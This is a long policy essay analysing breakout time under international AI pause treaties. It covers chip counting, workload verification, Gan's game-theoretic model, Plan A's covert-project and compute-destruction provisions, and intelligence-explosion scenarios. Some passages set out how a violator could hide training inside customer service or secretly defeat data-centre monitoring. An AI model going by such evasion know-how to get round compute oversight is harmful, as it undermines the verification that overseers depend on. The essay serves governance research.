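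Most proposals concentrate on chips, mainly because chips can be counted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* contrasts data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share, with compute, which is physical and which governments can measure and restrict. A stolen model is useless until somebody runs it on chips, so counting chips limits how much a thief can use it. But a violator that obtained the right weights could run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

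### How long a lead in models lasts

Developers regularly publish capable models, so the starting point for any violator keeps moving. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are behind the best commercial ones. He counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index.

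The weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 became the first model to score as high. Anyone with enough hardware could then have a model with that score without training one. If a treaty had set its threshold at that score, the breakout time for anyone with the hardware would have fallen to the time needed to download and install the model.

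Other releases took longer to catch up. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it appeared, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. The lag also grows between releases, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

How far open models lag behind the leading ones also depends on the skill and the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public questions, in which case the private-test figure is closer to the truth. Companies also have unreleased models that could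 be further ahead. But even ten months is a short lead for a negotiator who hopes to guarantee a breakout time of two or three years.

A developer can also narrow the gap through distillation, by training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. To the stronger model's owner, this looks like ordinary customer use unless the volume or pattern of questions is unusual. Distillation mainly helps weaker developers approach the best model on sale. It is unlikely on its own to take a violator far beyond the model it copies, so reaching a threshold well above every existing model would still require new research or training. Raschka's dates don't show how much of the catching up comes from distillation and how much from open-weight developers' own work.

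A country's own laboratories are a poor guide to its starting point in a breakout estimate, because a country with no serious AI company but enough chips can start from the best model anyone has published. A treaty that aimed to keep breakout times long would therefore have to restrict model releases everywhere, including in countries that had not signed it.

### Two kinds of dual use

Even a complete count of chips would show only how much computing a country could do, since the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. Enrichment plants have a similar problem, and people often call both technologies dual-use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that this label is too coarse, because almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. The paper distinguishes two properties that affect whether states can agree on limits.

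Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing may learn about many others, so states are less willing to let inspectors in.

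Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since the early modern period. Their results fall into four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: the best prospects for agreement | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

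Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, so AI does not add a new problem in this respect. Governments have let inspectors into nuclear plants partly because the plants are isolated and have few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. Inspecting a large data centre could reveal more, because it might serve banks, hospitals, software companies and an intelligence agency on the same day.

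Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the bottom right group and think that efforts to control its military uses will fail. Limits on training may be more workable than they suggest. Their concern was telling military AI systems from civilian ones, but an inspector checking a training limit does not need to know what the model is for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between the easy and hard cases. They are physical installations that need a lot of power and cooling, but the same cluster can be used for both permitted and forbidden work.

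Data centres clearly give less warning than enrichment plants because operators can convert them more quickly. Engineers connect an enrichment plant's centrifuges in chains arranged for a particular level of enrichment. To make weapons-grade uranium in a plant designed for reactor fuel, operators have to change the pipework or pass the uranium through again in batches. Inspectors can see the pipes and sample the gas. Even if inspectors arrive late, particles wiped from a surface may reveal what the plant produced.

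The operator of a data centre can switch from permitted to prohibited work by stopping one program and starting another, and can switch back afterwards. The chips, cables and building stay the same. The computation leaves no physical residue for an inspector to collect, only records, which the operator controls unless someone else has secured them in advance. Breakout at a declared data centre can therefore begin within minutes, and inspectors who visit once a month might see nothing unusual before or after it.

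Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to distinguish, however. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch sites. American analysts could tell the missiles and space rockets apart from outside, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

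*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would let inspectors limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that a cluster could serve customers but could not easily carry out a large training run. Training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while running a finished model for customers needs less communication between groups of chips. This difference may not last, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model many times and learning from the results, which is more like serving customers than pretraining is.

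### Checking the work instead of the machines

Researchers who study verification reply that inspectors can check what the chips are doing. An operator would declare every job, keep secure records, and let inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on equipment the inspectors trust. If a repeated job gives the recorded result, the declaration was probably true. Inspectors could also check that the declared jobs, idle time and breakdowns account for all the available chip-hours, which come to 7.2 million for ten thousand chips in a 30-day month.

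This is close to material accountancy, with chip-hours in place of kilograms, and has a similar problem with small errors. If 10% of the chip-hours in this example were missing, the operator could say the chips had been idle. In those missing chip-hours, H100s running at half their nominal speed could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow for any training run. Inspectors would need an independent record of when the chips were busy.

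Measurements of power use or network traffic could show whether chips are being used to train AI, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports important gaps. Classifiers can tell AI training from other work when customers have no reason to hide it, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise the work. They also become less accurate when a developer spreads training across several providers. Power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Researchers have begun to work on disguised training, and the measurements listed in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) include examples of training hidden inside what appears to be ordinary service to customers.

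More ambitious designs would build the check into the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) surveys proposals for secure areas within chips, tamper-proof enclosures, and devices that record all the traffic entering or leaving a cluster. Experts disagree about how soon such methods could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

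Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume that methods improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small sites. Their plan would need new monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly checked facility for analysing the results without exposing secrets. If states build these, a declared data centre could become easier to monitor than an enrichment plant, because the equipment would check the centre's computing continuously.

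The checks would also have to produce results while a training run was still under way. If a system discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, it "provides information, not a warning". By contrast, inspectors who learn late of a uranium violation may still find the material and remove it.

Inspectors can check workloads only on chips they have found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a violation falls, controls on new chips and on declared data centres will remain workable but the search for hidden chips will become intractable. A smaller site is harder to tell from an ordinary building, fewer employees know about it, and inspectors have many more buildings to search. Better monitoring of declared data centres would therefore give a violator more reason to use undeclared ones.

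## A model in which compliance shortens the warning

Even if inspectors could count every chip and neither side cheated, the time available to answer a later violation could shrink. The Iran deal kept that time from shrinking while its limits lasted. An AI pause might stop countries from developing more capable models but let them keep adding chips, since their customers need chips to run the permitted models. A country that broke such a pause in its third year would have far more compute than it had on the first day.

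Gan calculates how much difference this makes in a model of two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower is at the level the leader reached six months earlier. Both countries stop improving their AI models but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same while installed compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development, its breakout time is how long it takes to reach the leader's frozen level.

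### Catching up with a rival that has stopped

The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. There is more to learn when the gap is wide, so the model assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If G is the gap, a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research and d is the share closed by diffusion, the gap closes at a speed of

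a + d × G

If a and d stay constant and the gap starts at G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d × G₀ / a

The ratio u compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the follower is six units behind, where one unit is the progress it makes in its first month. Its own research supplies 0.2 of that unit and diffusion supplies 0.8. Then d is 0.8/6, or about 13.3% of the gap per month, and u is 4. The catch-up time is ln 5 / 0.133, or about 12 months. This is about twice as long as the original six-month lag suggests, because the follower slows down as it has less left to copy. It gains 0.6 units a month with three units left, and a third of a unit a month with one unit left.

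This formula alone would give the same 12 months on any day of the pause, because the gap does not change while both sides comply. But the follower's own research speeds up. In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute for research doubles its speed, so *a* doubles with each year of compliance. Putting 0.4 and then 0.8 into the formula gives the middle column below.

| Time both sides complied before the violation | Catch-up time, simple formula | Catch-up time, Gan's full model |
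|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 months | 12 months |
| One year | 8.2 months | 8.61 months |
| Two years | 5.2 months | 5.74 months |

In the full model, the follower's research also accelerates during the chase as its compute grows and its models improve. The fitted numbers therefore differ slightly from those in the simple version. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The simple version still shows why the catch-up time falls, and why it only roughly halves in two years although the follower's own research becomes four times as fast. Most of the follower's early progress comes from copying, which in this model does not speed up with more compute.

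For the leader to stay ahead, the time needed to detect a violation and restart must still be less than the catch-up time, unless the pause ends before the follower catches up. Suppose inspectors discover any violation within ten months and the leader can restart immediately. If a violation began on the first day of a two-year pause, they would discover it at least two months before the follower caught up. If it began a year later, the follower would overtake after 8.6 months, and inspectors could discover the violation about six weeks too late. This would happen even though inspections were no slower and tests of the two countries' permitted models showed the same gap as before. The agreement would have to require faster detection each year or end the pause earlier.

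### What the countries would pay to deter cheating

A country may comply even if it could probably get away with cheating. To find out when, Gan gives each government a payoff for every outcome. Each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and they share control equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both countries keep the pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

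| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other country does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other country advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each government would do better by advancing, whatever the other did, and both would end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5. Monitoring gives a cheat something to lose. If inspectors produce m findings a month on average, at random times, the chance that they catch a violation within a response window of w months is

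1 − e^(−mw)

If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. At a 32% chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Any higher chance of detection makes compliance the better choice. Inspectors who would miss about two attempts in three can therefore deter a government that weighs these odds.

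This is a much weaker guarantee than the breakout rule's, since it only requires the gamble to look bad in advance. If a government tried anyway, because it misjudged the odds or valued control more than its rivals thought, it would probably succeed. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause.

These two countries would refuse that much monitoring. In the example, monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by only 1.5, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Even at that rate, they would catch just under half of all attempts during the initial 12-month window.

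Deterrence requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, where 2.2 is what a successful breakout gains over a race. At the highest affordable level of monitoring, the window must therefore be at least

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, the last date at which the agreement can hold. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. At month 24, cooperation is worth 0.70 after subtracting the cost of monitoring, while racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would prefer to race.

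The calculation shows only that an agreement could hold until then. Two countries that expect each other to cheat would race even with monitoring. The model also assumes that every finding is true. False alarms, or evidence that one side could not show to the other, would make an agreement harder to keep.

### When neither country is ahead

If the two countries are equally capable when they pause, catch-up time is zero, and a country that cheats takes the lead on its first day. If any lead were enough to win, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how long a cheat would need to build a decisive lead, one large enough that the other country could no longer restore its position by restarting.

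Suppose a lead is decisive if it equals the progress a country would make in 12 months at full speed from the start of the pause. Research speed doubles every 12 months as compute grows, so the research done in the first t months is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Over 12 months this comes to 2 − 1 = 1. A country that cheats after a year of compliance starts at twice the speed and has to do the same amount of research:

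2 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1

2^(t/12) = 1.5

t = 12 × log₂(1.5) = 7.02 months

After two years it starts at four times the speed, and the same steps give 12 × log₂(1.25), or 3.86 months. More capable models also speed up research, but this does not affect the comparison, because a late cheat passes through the same levels of capability as an early one and gets the same help at each. For a decisive lead of L months and a violation after s months of compliance, the formula is

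t = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^(L/12) − 1) / 2^(s/12))

With the payoffs and monitoring costs used before, an agreement between equals can last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive, and until month 5.7 if a nine-month lead is decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, the countries cannot reach an agreement, because the window starts shorter than 6.89 months.

A decisive lead is a much less definite end point than 25 kg of uranium-235, because it depends on what a country could do with better AI before its rival caught up and how well the rival could defend itself in the meantime. Gan tries several lengths for this lead without claiming to know which is right.

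The example with a leader and a follower has a related weakness, because it treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat even though the same model suggests that the leader might recover. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader. It then has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the pace the leader would manage at the same level and date. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. If winning means building that AI first, this breakout fails. The 18.9-month limit applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could immediately use it against its rival.

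### How firm the dates are

Nobody should quote month 18.9 as the lifetime of a real treaty. Gan warns against this and recalculates the limit under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
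| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| A 12-month lead is decisive if the leader cheats | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

A follower that relies less on copying is more dangerous because its own research does not slow as it approaches the leader. If it has as much compute as the leader and does not copy at all, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months. In that case, the agreement cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

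Gan acknowledges that the values assigned to survival and control are invented. The game also assumes lower risks of catastrophe than the model's simulations produce. In those simulations, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause that both sides keep. With these figures in the game, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart, so the threat to restart does not deter the follower. By month 6.1, safety research during the pause has made a race safe enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. In a lower-risk version of the model, where full-speed development by one country leads to catastrophe 25% of the time instead of 75%, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

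The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Both figures are the group's own estimates, and the proposal gives no calculation for them. Even if the catch-up time is 12 months, how fast it shrinks depends on the size of the lead. By the simple formula, two years of compliance would reduce it to 6.8 months with a four-month lead but to 4.1 months with an eight-month lead. To close the wider gap in the same 12 months, the follower must be doing more of its own research.

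How fast compute grows during the pause matters a great deal. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, which is roughly how fast OpenAI's computing power has grown, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The same analysis estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Growth may slow even without a treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that larger projects will take longer to complete and that investors will commit money more gradually.

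*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same objection to a pause but without Gan's game theory. It compares the accumulating chips to dry wood stacked beside a fire. It quotes Plan A's forecast that compute would grow by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, or about 1.3-fold to twofold. At the twofold rate, the simple formula reaches the critical window after nearly three years, compared with 17 months at Gan's rate. At the 1.3-fold rate it takes more than eight years, so a build-up that slow could preserve enough warning for the whole of the plan's five-year pause.

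Forethought is more worried than these figures suggest, because it also counts the compute added before the pause and uses a steeper relationship between compute and speed. It cites an estimate that ten times the compute makes AI development about five times as fast once AI systems are doing the research, compared with about three times as fast in Gan's model. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time no matter how many chips a project has. An experiment that needs a week to give a result, for example, still needs a week with more compute. This is a good objection to the most extreme estimates, in which a year of progress takes a day. It also suggests that catch-up time would level off at some minimum instead of falling towards zero as it does in Gan's model.

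The model also assumes the follower can run its whole programme in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's designers expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips. If a follower could hide only 1.5% of its compute, its own research would run at about 12% of normal speed, and by the simple formula it would need about 26 months to catch up instead of 12. It could take longer, since copying a rival's methods also takes compute. If every new chip went to a monitored site, the hidden stock would not grow, so the pause would not make sneak-out faster. The window therefore shrinks mainly for breakout at declared data centres, where inspectors are most likely to notice a violation but the violator has far more compute to use before anyone stops it.

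### The analogy or the treaty

The fourth assumption behind the nuclear breakout time was that compliance limits capacity. This assumption fails in the model because the agreement lets the countries keep adding chips. If they stopped, the follower's research would be no faster in the third year than in the first, and the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause.

A nuclear agreement can fail in the same way, as the Iran deal would have done once its main limits expired. If the limits were equally loose, the warning would shrink faster for uranium than for AI. Suppose a plant needs 12 months to make enough material for one bomb, and the state adds centrifuges as fast as Gan's countries add chips. The plant would need three months after one year of compliance, and about three weeks after two. The amount of enrichment work is fixed, so four times as many centrifuges finish it in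 a quarter of the time, while four times as many chips only double the speed of research. The main fault is therefore in agreements that don't cap capacity, and the nuclear comparison is useful because it shows that they need a cap.

*AI breakout time* (2026) proposes choosing a breakout time first and working back to the permitted level of AI, with a cap on how many chips any one organisation could hold. In its example, a pause that allows GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as one that allows only the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. If someone released a model above the permitted level, the cap would be lowered. The proposed target of two to three years includes a margin for error, in the hope that the true breakout time would be at least one year. A limit on the size of training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would not replace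 the cap on chips, because a violator could ignore it and train on all the chips it had accumulated for serving customers.

Stopping the growth of AI compute would cost far more than limiting Iran's centrifuges did, because so much of the economy uses the same chips. Gan's model does not include that cost. Forethought leans towards first trying a freeze on new chips and chip factories while allowing slow improvements in methods, mainly because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already paid for. It also sees two serious drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text may be easier to supervise than smaller ones that reach the same ability through less transparent methods, and new methods are more likely than new chips to leak to a covert project.

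A cap on chips would not limit that second source of growth. The compute needed for a given capability has recently been falling about sixfold a year, and even a pause that bans the use of better methods may let researchers keep discovering them. Under Plan A, the treaty's members would decide which published methods were too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a violator could then adopt all the forbidden methods at once.

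Other measures could gain time without a freeze. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, for instance through better security at AI companies, raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If both countries do the same safety research, the agreement can hold until month 25.5, but only because cooperation becomes more valuable and each country will give up more to protect it. The warning time still shrinks at the same rate. Between equal rivals, even a complete freeze on chips and methods would only stop the warning time from shrinking. Negotiators would still have to guess its length, because it depends on how large a lead is decisive.

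## Scenario estimates of a violator's speed

A centrifuge works at the same rate whether the uranium inside it is barely enriched or almost weapons-grade. AI research may speed up as it progresses, because the systems it produces can do some of the research that leads to the next ones. The last part of the work toward a forbidden capability could then take much less time than the first. No violator has ever tried to reach one, so forecasters use scenarios. Their estimates for breaking a single agreement range from less than a day to more than ten years.

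### When the product does the work

Partly enriched uranium also shortens a state's breakout time, but only because the state has less enrichment left to do, and an analyst can calculate how much.

A capable AI model can shorten the last stretch in two ways. It leaves less to achieve, and it can work on what remains. How much the second effect matters depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each step of progress doubles the speed of research, the first step takes 12 months, and each later step needs k times as much research as the one before. Step n then takes

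12 × (k/2)ⁿ⁻¹ months

| Growth in research needed per step (k) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no harder) | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.75 | 28 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 57 |

Each step is quicker than the last if k is below 2, but progress slows down if k is above 2, even though AI is doing the research. If k is 1.5, any number of steps would fit into four years unless something else stopped them. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* calls the case where progress speeds up a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves enormously within months or years, mainly by using existing compute better.

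A violator's software progress would eventually reach a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that methods could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over the research. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of AI development, so the limit might be well beyond any threshold a treaty would set.

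The usual objection is that AI researchers, like human ones, would need chips to test their ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, and that better methods account for about half of AI's growth since 2020. That is true, but human researchers made those gains while their supply of chips was also growing, so the gains don't show how far AI researchers would get with a fixed supply. Most forecasters therefore assume that compute limits the speed of AI research without stopping it. On that assumption, a violator's speed depends heavily on how many chips it has.

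### Plan A and its hidden project

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. It tells a year-by-year story of Plan A, a deal between governments. Larsen and his colleagues recommend the deal without predicting that governments will make it, but they do predict what would follow if it were made.

In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and have inspections in place in 2030, when the AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Developers publish their research, and an international consortium decides which published methods are too dangerous to use. Permitted models keep improving, mostly because developers train them with more compute. In the mid-2030s the countries pause development when AI reaches about the level of the best human experts, and they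 allow superintelligence only in 2040.

Plan A relies on growth in compute because chips are less likely to leak than methods, and because extra chips let developers use safer but less efficient designs.

A country could cheat by hiding chips before the deal begins. According to the plan's estimate, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese attempt that starts a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 0.5%, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find the chips later.

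The covert project in the story is smaller, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project has 0.25% of the total, or 0.5% of the share that goes to AI research. It also has fewer chips than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, says that a project on hidden chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. One reader worked out from the story that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence a year later. The reader was baffled that a year of work would take more than ten, since the pause begins roughly a year short of superintelligence and the violators can read nearly all the research published after that.

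The paper's answer is that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. A rough calculation supports this, using the AI Futures Project's estimate of a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute. Suppose a leading company with a fifth of the world's research compute, about 20 million H100-equivalents, would have finished in a year. The covert project has a fortieth of the company's compute, so it would work about 13 times more slowly and need about 13 years. With the threefold speed-up in Gan's model, it would need only about six.

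Published methods would shorten either figure. One of the plan's authors estimates that, with research fully open, 38% of progress in AI would reach covert projects in a form they could use. The estimate falls to 24% if only selected auditors see the details, and to 7% with near-total secrecy. The plan accepts the larger leak, and the shorter breakout time that results, because openness lets outsiders check whether a company's work is safe.

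A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* doubts that a hidden project would be so harmless. By a common estimate, the human brain performs about one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations) a second, and 1.5 million H100s perform at least 1.5 million times as many. A violator with methods as efficient as the brain's could therefore run a very large team of artificial researchers. The reply was that this is a reason to restrict progress in methods, because methods, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. The commenter also asked what would stop a secret team from rediscovering a forbidden method by itself, which is harder to answer.

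Commenters on the AI Futures Project's launch post had a similar argument. One expected researchers to find and publish a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, and wanted the law to stop them from sharing such ideas. Another thought this unlikely, saying that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small training runs have gained much less from new methods than large ones. But if the first commenter is right, the estimate of more than a decade would not hold.

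Chip wear would also slow a violator, because chips may last about five years under heavy use and a covert project would struggle to replace them. The paper also predicts that lie detectors and better inspection technology will expose any such project by 2040, although this depends on technology that nobody has yet invented.

Several authors disagreed about covert projects while writing, and they still consider the estimate very uncertain. One estimates a roughly 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other side to act. A government told only that cheating takes more than a decade would not guess that the risk was this high.

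### The same agreement, broken in the open

The same author thinks it is more likely that the deal breaks down or badly weakens, with a chance of about 50% over the first ten years. The violator would then have its declared data centres as well as whatever it had hidden. Forethought's critique of Plan A is mainly about this case. Forethought calculates from the plan's own forecasts that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

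The table shows how long it would take, with different amounts of compute, to do work that would have needed a year without the deal. The first row is the hypothetical covert project described above.

| Compute, relative to the project that needs a year | Fivefold speed-up per tenfold compute | Threefold speed-up (as in Gan's model) |
|---|---|---|
| One fortieth (covert project) | 13 years | 6 years |
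| The same | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 times | 10 weeks | 4 months |
| 100 times (2033) | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 14 hours | 4 days |

Forethought's alarming figures and the plan's reassuring ones are therefore compatible. Both are based on the assumption that compute sets the speed of research, and they differ because Forethought's violator has thousands of times as many chips as the plan's.

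The short times are more doubtful than the long ones. Forethought gets from a year to 14 hours by applying the fivefold rule four times in a row. This calculation goes far beyond what researchers have observed and includes no minimum time for experiments.

The starting figure of one year is also uncertain. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a 2023 analysis, gave only a 10% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of AI research to all of it within a year, about 30% for under three years, and 70% for under ten. If the takeoff would have taken ten years without the deal, a hundredfold rise in compute would cut it to about five months. That is much longer than two weeks, but still less than half the one-year breakout time that American negotiators wanted for Iran.

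Banned methods, by contrast, would make a violator faster, and a uranium enricher has no comparable reserve of unused methods. If the methods that the consortium had held back halved the compute needed for a given result each year for three years, they would be worth about as much as having eight times as many chips. The 15 days in the table would then become three or four.

Forethought also says the number of possible violators would grow during the 2030s, as more companies and countries gained enough chips and know-how for a dangerously fast takeoff. A government that thought a rival might be days from superintelligence would be tempted to move first, so a short breakout time can itself undermine the agreement.

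How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If uncontrolled development was almost certain to end in catastrophe, a faster version of it could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any sudden takeoff, as the usual objection to an intelligence explosion holds, then years of building data centres under the deal would have removed that obstacle.

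Forethought describes another way to cheat, in which the violator secretly defeats the monitoring in its declared data centres, starts the forbidden research there, and keeps copying the results to a safe place. This combines the secrecy of a small hidden project, or sneak-out, with nearly all the chips of an open breakout. The trade-off between secrecy and speed that Moniz described for Iran would therefore hold only while the monitoring worked.

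Kokotajlo acknowledged to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that countries that resumed racing might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had otherwise. The plan addresses this by ensuring that most of that compute would be destroyed.

### Destroying the data centres

Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other country. If either side broke the deal, the data centres built under it would be destroyed. The two countries would keep smaller reserves of chips, divided between them roughly as chips were before the deal. Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

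The locations are meant to make the data centres' destruction likely and reasonably peaceful. American staff could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but they could wreck it as they left. The authors fear that if the data centres were far from the rival's territory, the two countries might fight over them, one might seize and hold them, or neither would bother to destroy them.

Forethought doubts the arrangement for three reasons. Inspectors might need several days to confirm a violation, and by then the takeoff could be over. The violator might disable the shutdown system in its chips or send troops to protect the buildings. The other country might also decide not to act.

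The last of these is the hardest to fix. Both the injured country and the violator would lose their data centres. To prevent quick rebuilding, they would also have to give up their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because in Plan A it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040 but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from firing first, but here the same fear would discourage the victim from carrying out the punishment.

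Forethought's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies. *Additional research for Plan A* also considers Forethought's alternative of limiting compute instead of methods, and adds that this might be easier to enforce.

If the threat works, the violator is left with roughly its old stock of chips, and a takeoff that would have taken a year before the deal would again take about a year, or less if better methods have spread. If the threat fails, the table gives two weeks in 2033. An official who asked for Plan A's breakout time could therefore correctly be told two weeks, a year or more than a decade, depending on how the violator cheated and whether its rival's threat worked.

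Each route also calls for different preparations. A response that takes three months might be quick enough to stop a secret project in its second year, but it would be too slow to stop a violator that had taken over its declared data centres. A system that shuts down declared chips within an hour would not affect half a million chips hidden in a cave. Negotiators need to compare breakout time with detection and response time separately for each route.

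### A target of two or three years

The September 2026 proposal to choose a breakout time first avoids some of this confusion because it defines the violator as a skilled team with ample resources. It also defines the endpoint as either AI that improves itself without human help or AI that can help carry out a biological attack on people, and it requires that the team need at least two to three years to reach that endpoint.

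The author chose such a long target because feedback may speed up progress as it goes, which could make the estimate badly wrong. If the estimate is three times too long, aiming for three years gives one year, while aiming for one year gives only four months, and the author would rather have the first outcome. The author thinks slow institutions need at least one year to react, partly because many organisations hold their most senior meetings only once a year, but admits that this minimum is somewhat arbitrary.

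A threefold margin is about right for uncertainty about how quickly research gets harder. In the first table, changing only that assumption moves the time for three steps from 21 months to 57, a factor of 2.7. But the violator's starting point, its chips and the effect of those chips on its speed are also uncertain, and these errors can add up.

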